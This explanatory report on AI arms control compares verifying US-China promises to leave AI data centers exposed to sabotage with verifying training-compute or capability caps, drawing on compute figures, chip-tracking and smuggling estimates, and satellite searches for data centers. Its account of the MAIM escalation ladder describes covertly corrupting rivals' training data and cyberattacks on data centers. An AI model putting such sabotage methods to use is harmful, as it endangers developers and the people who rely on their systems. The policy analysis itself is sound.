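# Verifying that rivals' AI sites are exposed to attack, compared with verifying limits on AI training and capability

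## Two promises rivals could make about AI data centers

In arms control, verification means checking that another state keeps an agreement. Any deal over advanced AI between rival powers, chiefly the United States and China, would depend on it as heavily as the nuclear treaties did. Strategists have proposed two kinds of deal. In the first, each state leaves its AI data centers open to attack by building no bunkers, keeping no secret sites and not scattering its chips, so that the other side could always stop a project it feared. In the second, each state accepts a limit on either the computation used to train a model or what the finished model can do. Part of the appeal of the first deal is that outsiders might find it easier to check.

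### Why frontier AI needs large sites

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers through repeated arithmetic until the model's outputs improve. Training the most capable models, called frontier AI, takes tens of thousands of specialized chips that share the work and constantly exchange partial results. Developers therefore pack the chips into a few large halls, with fast links between the chips and enough power lines and cooling equipment to run them. "Compute" means both these chips and data centers and the amount of calculation they perform.

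The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second and, with its supporting equipment, draws about 1 kilowatt. A newer chip that works three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents.

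Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need more than 3,000 years, and 100,000 of them would need almost twelve days. Chips never sustain full speed throughout a training run, and at a third of that speed the job takes about five weeks. The site draws 100 megawatts during training, roughly the average consumption of 80,000 American homes.

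This physical bulk makes agreements about AI conceivable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, growing about a millionfold. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. An agreement to keep AI sites exposed to attack and an agreement to limit training would both rely on AI's need for this physical hardware.

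### The threat of sabotage

The best-known case for keeping data centers open to attack is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that had it alone might develop weapons no rival could answer, perhaps even ones that undo nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Since either outcome could threaten a rival government's survival, they expect the rival to sabotage the project rather than wait. If every state expects this of the others, racing for dominance stops looking worthwhile. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured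 destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Sabotage here includes much more than bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or hacking its employees' phones. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or planted insiders corrupt the training data or spoil a training run, so that the model turns out worse than it should and nobody is sure why. The third step is open cyberattacks on a site's cooling systems or on nearby power plants. The fourth is physical strikes on data centers, which they expect states will probably not need. The last is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

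All of this depends on rivals being able to reach the data centers, and the obvious countermeasure is to build them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would be slow, expensive and difficult. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and total spending could run to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer under rock is a hard engineering problem, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Rivals could still reach the site through hackers and insiders, or wreck it during construction. In a later defense of the idea, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also argue that the sites are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily.

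Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to promise not to fortify their data centers, even though fortification is a poor bet. They argue that a mere rumor of a fortress could push a government into striking early, and that "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications" would help keep the standoff steady. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty's logic was that both sides were safer without such defenses, because a country with good ones might believe it could strike first and survive the reply.

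The parallel is limited because the 1972 treaty protected each side's power to hit back after an attack, while MAIM would protect each side's power to attack a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference, describing nuclear deterrence as retaliation and MAIM as preemption. Whether such a threat would restrain anyone is disputed, but that question is separate from whether inspectors could check the promise.

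*Superintelligence Strategy* is much less favorable toward agreements to stop or slow training. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium that would take effect once models showed dangerous abilities. They argue that militaries want exactly those abilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Their preference for the threat of sabotage over a limit on training therefore depends partly on their judgment of what inspectors can check.

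They still want inspections, though, with states using the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain them. A government could then tell a project that might upset the balance of power from a data center running a chatbot for shoppers. They also speculate about AI systems that would examine a rival's code on the spot and report only whether the site complied. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and treat verification as a later stage that deterrence should reach. They say a minimal MAIM needs no new treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

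### What each promise covers

An exposure limit is an agreement not to harden, conceal or disperse AI computing, so that a rival could disable it. The understandings that Hendrycks and colleagues propose concern hardening, which means protecting a site against attack, for example by burying it or surrounding it with air defenses. A limit on hardening alone would be easy to evade in two ways. A state could leave all its known data centers unprotected and train its most dangerous model at a secret one, so the agreement must also require states to declare every site above some size. A state could also declare every site but spread its chips over a thousand small buildings, too many for a few strikes to stop the work, so the agreement must forbid dispersal as well.

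An exposure limit is most naturally read as a limit mainly on physical protection. Good computer security also protects a site from attack, since most rungs of the MAIM ladder below open violence involve hacking. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to guard their models closely against theft by terrorists and other rogue actors, and a ban on every kind of protection would conflict with that advice.

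A training cap is an agreed ceiling on the computation used to train an AI model. A capability limit is an agreed ceiling on what AI models can do, however developers made them. Two invented treaty clauses show how much both differ from an exposure limit.

> Clause A. Each party shall declare every site that holds more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, shall keep nine tenths of its AI chips at no more than thirty such sites, and shall not bury any of these sites or defend them against attack.

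> Clause B. Neither party shall train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP, nor train or operate any model able to conduct AI research without human help.

An exposure limit concerns where and how the chips are housed, while a training cap or a capability limit concerns what people do with them. For example, a declared site might have 100,000 H100-equivalents in open country, with no defenses. All spring, the operators use the chips to answer questions from paying customers. In June they switch them to a single training run, which passes 10^26 FLOP about five weeks later. This breaks Clause B but not Clause A, because the chips, the buildings and the fence are all where they were. If the same chips were inside a mountain and used only for weather forecasts, the site would break Clause A but not Clause B.

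The two halves of Clause B also differ from each other. A training cap uses computation as a proxy for danger, but the proxy becomes less accurate as methods improve, because the same 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model than it did a year earlier. A capability limit addresses the danger directly, but it requires measuring what a model can do, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a model's own developers find many of its properties hard to verify.

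### How states check a promise

Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which each party lists what it has and where. For AI, the declaration might list every large site, with its number of chips and its power supply. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it makes any large data center missing from the list a violation, so whoever finds one doesn't have to show what the chips inside were doing.

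National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it uses to check a rival without entering its territory. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses relied on them and barred each side from interfering with the other's. They are well suited to monitoring large outdoor things that change slowly, such as construction work, power lines and cooling plant, but a satellite photograph does not show which calculation a chip is performing.

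On-site inspection involves sending inspectors into a data center or leaving their instruments there. Inspectors can count chips and look for reinforced walls. With enough access, they might also attempt workload verification, which means checking what calculations a known set of chips has performed. Governments tend to resist this kind of access because inspectors also see things they were not sent to check.

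*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, opens with the nuclear test talks of early 1963, which show how much can depend on that resistance. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, the Soviet Union would accept three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and those continued for decades.

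An exposure limit might be the AI counterpart of that partial ban, a lesser promise that rivals can check from a distance while the more important one has to wait until inspectors are allowed in. Or it might need the same inspectors as a training cap. In that case, a state willing to admit them could agree to limit training directly and would gain little from staying vulnerable. The questions are therefore which promise is harder to check and whether the answer makes an exposure limit pointless.

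The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the location of compute, which an exposure limit needs, among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. The list also includes the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and running models, which is a good part of what a training cap needs. A first look at the technical side therefore does not decide between the two promises.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

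No two governments have agreed to an exposure limit, a training cap or a capability limit. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to both governments' official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

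The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". The most specific item was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work. The rule covers the use of AI in war and does not limit what either country may train or where the chips are located.

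The closest thing to a capability limit now under discussion is a proposal from OpenAI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) set out the details in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI labs would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should lie, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

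Governments also disagree about whether anyone should do the checking. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to promote a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). But Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The G20's leaders meet in mid-December in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet.

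## The argument that a promise of exposure is redundant

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI as "toothless" because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Yet the understanding they propose on fortification would also need verification. The two positions are consistent only if fortification is much easier to verify than training. A skeptic can answer that it isn't, and that states able to verify one promise could verify the other.

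### The four premises

No published work seems to set this argument out in full. The version below is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author.

1. An exposure limit reassures a rival only if the state has no significant undeclared compute.
2. Ruling out undeclared compute is also the hardest part of verifying a training cap.
3. Once a state has declared all its compute and opened it to inspectors, checking how the state uses it takes little more.
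4. A verified training cap gives a rival the safety that exposure would give, without the threat of attack.

So wherever states could verify exposure they could verify a cap, and exposure adds little.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes closest to this argument among published work. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. They want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They also consider a world in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They argue that this world would be more stable if states let each other monitor more and dismantled some data centers and chip factories, and that with such changes it becomes "similar to a global Off Switch". They ask whether states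 could ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines, but they do not call such a ban redundant. They also ask how measures adopted under the threat of sabotage might help states reach an Off Switch later.

Other writers on MAIM also propose exposure and verification together. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list a treaty with China, better verification technology and "making AI intentionally vulnerable to attack" among the possible steps toward upholding MAIM. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that the standoff could last for years only with sound verification, since each side would otherwise feel pressure to defect first. A reader who defends MAIM in a comment under the joint essay goes further, suggesting that states that prefer mutual vulnerability might leave their infrastructure unhardened and also disclose how much compute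 they have, where it is and what it is being used for.

Anyone who can check what the compute is doing can already check a training cap. The objection is therefore close to correct against the fullest version of MAIM, which includes such checks. The harder case is a more limited agreement, in which states verify exposure and little else.

### What the threat of attack adds

Premise 4 concerns the value of the agreements, and much of its support comes from critics of MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that under MAIM each side would scrutinize the other's AI program with near-paranoid intensity, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He recommends the opposite of an exposure limit. The two powers would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would hide, disperse and harden parts of its own infrastructure.

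MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also identifies a circularity. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise treats a rival's progress as harder to watch than MAIM's proponents admit. An agreed training cap with inspectors already in place would avoid this circularity.

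Still, inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a robust way "to detect and deny violations". Denying a violation requires some power to stop the project, which rivals keep if the site stays exposed to attack. A cap could rely on other penalties, such as trade sanctions or a cutoff of new chips, but those might take effect long after the forbidden model was finished. Premise 4 therefore holds only for a cap that has its own means of enforcement.

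### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The conclusion can mean two things. On the strong reading, a state that can verify exposure can also verify a training cap without any further methods or access. A single counterexample would refute this. On the weak reading, verifying a cap takes extra work, but little compared with the work of verifying exposure. Judging the weak reading requires estimating the work involved in both, and one check can be harder than another in several ways.

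A check is technically harder if inspectors lack a reliable method or have only an expensive one. It is more intrusive if the host has to reveal more of what it would rather keep private. A check can be intrusive without being technically hard. *If you can’t trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. X-raying a container is not especially difficult, but having a rival's officials at the factory gate for twenty years is intrusive. The technical problem is worse with computers because the two sides have no chip design that both trust.

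A missed or late detection can also do more damage under one check than under another. Barnett and Scher discuss this in terms of breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must notice and respond within that time.

Either promise can be the less forgiving of gaps in inspection. Burying a large data center takes years, so inspectors who visit twice a year would probably see the digging. Operators can switch chips from serving customers to training far more quickly, and inspectors on the same schedule could miss an entire five-week training run. But overlooking a site may do more harm under an exposure limit, because the honest state has left its own data centers open to attack while the cheating state has a project that nobody can attack.

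Combining the two promises does not remove the time pressure. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress just short of the point where AI rapidly improves itself, but let the number of chips keep growing. Each country would place its data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought calculates from the proposal's own estimates that a burst of self-improvement that would have lasted a year at the start would last only about two weeks by 2033. If inspectors needed several days to detect a violation, the response could come too late, even with every data center exposed.

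### The work both promises share

The scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) helps show how much of the work overlaps. It starts from the principle that if a state has enough computing capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. Inspectors must find existing chips that the state has hidden, track new chips until they reach a monitored site, and make sure that nobody uses the chips at monitored sites to break the agreement.

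An exposure limit and a training cap both require inspectors to search for hidden chips and track new ones. Otherwise, a state could already have a hidden project beyond its rival's reach, or could build one later from new chips. But only a cap requires inspectors to know what the chips at a declared site are calculating. Under an exposure limit, they instead need to establish whether the state has buried or defended the site.

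This supports premise 2 so far. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as a violation requires less compute, the search for hidden chips fails first, because a small data center looks much like any other building. Tracking new chips is more robust because few companies can make them, and monitoring known chips is more robust because inspectors can deal with them one by one.

That ranking covers only technical difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which they say may cause trouble before the technical limits do. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Their control regime would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, along with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. A government might find that harder to accept than a rival's search for secret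 sites, much of which would happen outside its territory. Premise 2 may therefore be false politically even if it is true technically.

The search could also be brief. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states that track every new chip need to look for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, since no more can be hidden afterward. Monitoring what the known chips do would last as long as the agreement. A comparison that counted only the first year's costs would therefore understate the cost of the cap.

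Premise 3 also assumes that the state has declared "all" its compute, and what counts as "all" depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten review eight proposals, four of which set strict ceilings on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100-equivalents and runs them at a third of full speed. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half days but would need nine and a half years to reach 10^27. Inspectors could therefore overlook the site for a while without much harm under the higher ceiling, but not under the lower one. The proposal with the lowest ceiling also calls for monitoring at a threshold of 16 H100s, whereas Clause A requires declarations only for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents.

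A promise of exposure and a strict cap need the same kind of search, but not always an equally thorough one. People who want exposure mainly to stop bids for dominance expect those bids to take enormous amounts of compute, so they can accept a coarser search than a strict cap requires.

### What access to a building leaves unknown

The racks in a data hall look the same whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a new one. Access to a data center therefore reveals less about what happens there than premise 3 implies.

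Research on verification already separates locating data centers from checking the training done in them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized training from unauthorized data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats the location of compute as a goal of its own, and says physical inspections for that purpose could begin immediately if states granted access to the data centers. Such inspections would establish where the chips are, but a training cap would still need some form of workload verification.

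Suppose a state accepts both Clause A and Clause B and declares three sites. The first holds 100,000 H100-equivalents and runs a chatbot for paying customers. The second holds 40,000 and belongs to an AI laboratory. The third holds 12,000 and produces weather forecasts. One team of inspectors checks the exposure limit and another checks the training cap.

| Question | Exposure team | Training-cap team |
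|---|---|---|
| Does the state have large sites it has not declared? | Must answer | Must answer |
| Do the three sites hold the declared number of chips? | Must answer | Must answer |
| Where have newly made chips gone? | Must answer | Must answer |
| Has the state buried or defended any of the sites? | Must answer | Can ignore |
| Do these sites hold at least nine tenths of the state's AI chips? | Must answer | Can ignore |
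| What have the chips at each site calculated since the last visit? | Can ignore | Must answer |
| Have several sites worked on the same model? | Can ignore | Must answer |
| What are the chips at small, undeclared sites doing? | Can ignore | Must answer if they could exceed the cap together |

The question about shared models matters because a cap applies to a model, wherever the computation takes place. The chatbot company might spend 6 × 10^25 FLOP training a model, which would take its site about three weeks at a third of full speed. It then sends the file to the laboratory, which adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP over seven or eight weeks. Neither site has performed 10^26 FLOP of training, but the finished model has received 1.2 × 10^26. The cap team therefore has to trace models between buildings, while the exposure team can judge each building separately.

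The small sites cause a different problem, because Clause A lets a state keep a tenth of its chips outside the large sites. With 152,000 H100-equivalents at the three declared sites, that allows almost 17,000 elsewhere. If operators could link those chips without losing efficiency, the chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about seven months at a third of full speed, and the exposure team could correctly report full compliance throughout.

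Counting chips is sometimes enough to verify a cap. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could largely ignore it if it worked alone. The weather center would need only about three months at full speed, so its inspectors would have to know more than the size of its computer.

Clause B's ban on models able to conduct AI research without human help widens the gap. Even a perfect record of every calculation would not show whether a model had that ability, so someone would have to test it. MIRI notes that developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, through further training and added software, with results they cannot fully predict. An honest test could therefore be out of date within two months.

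The two kinds of verification also require different amounts of trust. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists what rivals would have to trust even under heavy monitoring, including declarations, inspectors, monitoring hardware and the rules for classifying what it records. Verifying an exposure limit depends mostly on the declarations and inspectors, while verifying a training cap would probably depend on everything in the list, including a rule about which calculations count as training.

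### What remains of the two conclusions

The chatbot site refutes the strong conclusion. Its operators could begin a forbidden training run without changing anything the exposure team checks, so the fact that inspectors can verify exposure does not mean they can verify a training cap.

A defender of the strong conclusion could reply that inspectors do not have to understand the calculations if they can stop them. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort, arguing that a complete shutdown remains reliable when monitoring leaves doubts. Because chips cannot train anything without power, inspectors could verify a total halt if they knew where all the chips were and had permission to enter and keep them switched off. But the halt would also end the chatbot and the weather forecasts, which Clause B allows. The reply therefore works for a ban on all use of the chips, but not for a cap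 meant to let ordinary work continue.

The weak conclusion survives as a claim about how much effort verification takes, and nobody can yet settle it. Friedman reports that an assessment of verification published with the AI Futures Project's proposal concedes that many of the essential systems do not exist. Core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Some of that work would also help verify an exposure limit, so the gap affects both sides of the comparison. If ruling out undeclared compute takes years of intelligence work and thousands of inspections, monitoring known chips may take little effort by comparison. If satellites and chip records can do most of that work, workload verification would account for much of the total effort, and an exposure limit would take considerably less effort to check.

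## Finding computing that was never declared

Inspectors can look for undeclared compute in two ways. They can trace each AI chip from the factory to a buyer and then to a building, and ask about any chip that never turns up. They can also search the territory for buildings that might be data centers, and ask about any that are missing from the declaration. By tracing chips, inspectors might learn that 50,000 are missing but not where they went, and by searching the territory they might find a secret building without knowing whether it was the only one.

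In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart put more trust in tracking chips than in searching for buildings, though they would monitor both. They argue that secret data centers may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Chips are also more closely tied to AI work, which is what an agreement would regulate. Finally, as distributed training improves, developers will be able to split one training run among many distant data centers, so there may be no single large building to find.

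An exposure limit regulates buildings, so a search for buildings is the more direct check on it. Distributed training threatens both exposure limits and training limits, since a state that could train a frontier model across a hundred small sites would be hard to attack and to inspect.

### Counting chips

New chips are the easier part, because few companies can make them. TSMC makes most of the processors and does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new frontier chip from these few plants into a monitored data center. Because there are so few plants, governments could also halt production if the tracking failed. A plant able to make frontier chips is too large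 and complex for anyone to build secretly now, and probably for some years.

Some of this supply chain would be more open to one side than to the other. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks the AI industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI compute than Nvidia does, measured by rated speed. American inspectors could compare the older part of a Chinese declaration with Nvidia's sales records. To check the newer part, they would need Huawei's books and access to the Chinese factories that make its chips, so they would depend on records kept by the side they were inspecting.

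Chips already in use are harder to trace, because no agreement required anyone to record where they went. The best public account is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It estimates total sales from chip companies' revenue and figures from market analysts, then divides the total among owners using company disclosures and press reports. From these data, Koopmanschap and Barten take a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Although they call these units chips, the figures are evidently in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents and a quarter of the world total. The number of physical chips that inspectors would have to count is therefore different.

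Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI does not list separately, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

A million H100-equivalents is also about the size of one past accounting error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch AI found it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated both that category and the world total by around that amount. Inspectors with the companies' ledgers would do better than outsiders working from earnings calls, but they would still have to account for chips in transit or storage. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had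 taken delivery of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million, assuming that installation takes three months. On any given day, several million H100-equivalents could therefore be in warehouses, in trucks or at server assemblers for innocent reasons.

These totals are also a year old. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the world total would be roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the untraced share stayed the same, the untraced amount would also have grown 2.5-fold.

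The accounts show who owns the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. American cloud companies, for example, build data centers abroad and rent them to others. Location matters most for a verification agreement, and record-keeping on location has already been put to a difficult test.

### What smuggling shows about the accounts

The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips were smuggled in, using two methods. The first adds up allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations, which reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators detected a quarter of the smuggling, with anything from 10 to 80 percent considered plausible.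 The second method starts from the number of dealers in China's gray market and the volume each one sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's.

Some of the evidence came from comparing records, as inspectors would. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to press reports, a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in the company's data centers. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing processors reached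 China. Such comparisons are much better at showing that something is wrong than at showing where the chips are.

In one respect this was a harder test than a treaty would be, because the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce American export controls. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to help track new chips. But the smuggled chips have already arrived, and any count would have to start with them.

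Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many of them presumably work in ordinary data centers that Beijing could declare. American inspectors would have difficulty checking that declaration. If China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, they could not tell from the accounts alone whether it had declared them all or left out half, because 500,000 and one million are both well within Epoch AI's range.

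The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives the most confident estimate of what a full search could achieve. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project. Most chips are in data centers that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

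That is well beyond what outsiders have managed. Of the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project assumes that two governments have made a deal and opened their companies' files, while Koopmanschap and Barten worked from public sources.

The 1.5 percent is also a much larger number of chips for the American side than for China. American cloud companies owned over 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is more than 200,000. China had about 2 million, including smuggled chips, so its 1.5 percent would be about 30,000. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than twenty times that. American inspectors could therefore reach 98.5 percent in China only if they found nearly all of the smuggled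 chips, using evidence that the sellers and buyers had tried to erase.

### Looking for buildings

Public searches for data centers have improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the sites that house 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* confirms that this figure dates from November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44 percent across 86 sites by September 2026, and its *Methodology* gives 46 percent on December 3, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The share roughly tripled in a year, even though the total was also growing fast.

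Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the remaining 54 percent should not be treated as hidden. Many of the unlisted sites are probably ordinary data centers that its small research staff has not yet reached.

The researchers usually start with a clue from a news story, a company announcement or a local rumor, then check satellite pictures. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings, which resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of rows of cooling units around the building or on its roof, backup generators along its sides, and a nearby electrical substation. They can also get a good estimate of a data center's size from its cooling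 equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, measured the fans and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit.

The method relies heavily on permits like that one, and most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often publish them. It is unlikely to work as well in countries that publish little. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the three visual clues. Satellite pictures can at least correct what companies announce. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures with official statements for a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and the pictures did not always match the statements. The study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.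 Smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and have no distinctive appearance.

Inspectors need to know how small a site can be and still be found. The most specific evidence comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. The sample included only four of the smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

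This is thin evidence for such an important line, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis. The success rate also covers only the sites that the program should have found. A search of a whole country would depend just as much on how often the program mistook a factory for a data center, because people would have to follow up each false alarm.

Still, there are physical reasons to expect a line somewhere near that size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit on about 2,000 square meters, but its heat requires an array of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the installation fits in a 12-meter shipping container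 and has ordinary air-conditioning units.

Even some large sites would probably be hard to identify. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. Analysts measure heat and electricity, but each new generation of chips does more computation for the same amount of either. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI site, the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

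Electricity records could help inspectors find data centers that look ordinary from above. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office or a shop. But inspectors looking for a 10-megawatt site would also have to sort through smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A 100-kilowatt site is one among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

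A government can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without permission, but it needs access to the rival's airspace to fly aircraft low over sites, and help from the rival's power companies to get electricity records. Satellite photography, the only one of these methods that needs no cooperation, works mainly for large sites. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. These would matter most for sites too small for satellites alone to find.

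All these results concern buildings that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state made a serious effort to hide computing, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence. They add that a site at the upper end would be hard to hide, that there is little research on the subject, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the published work suggests.

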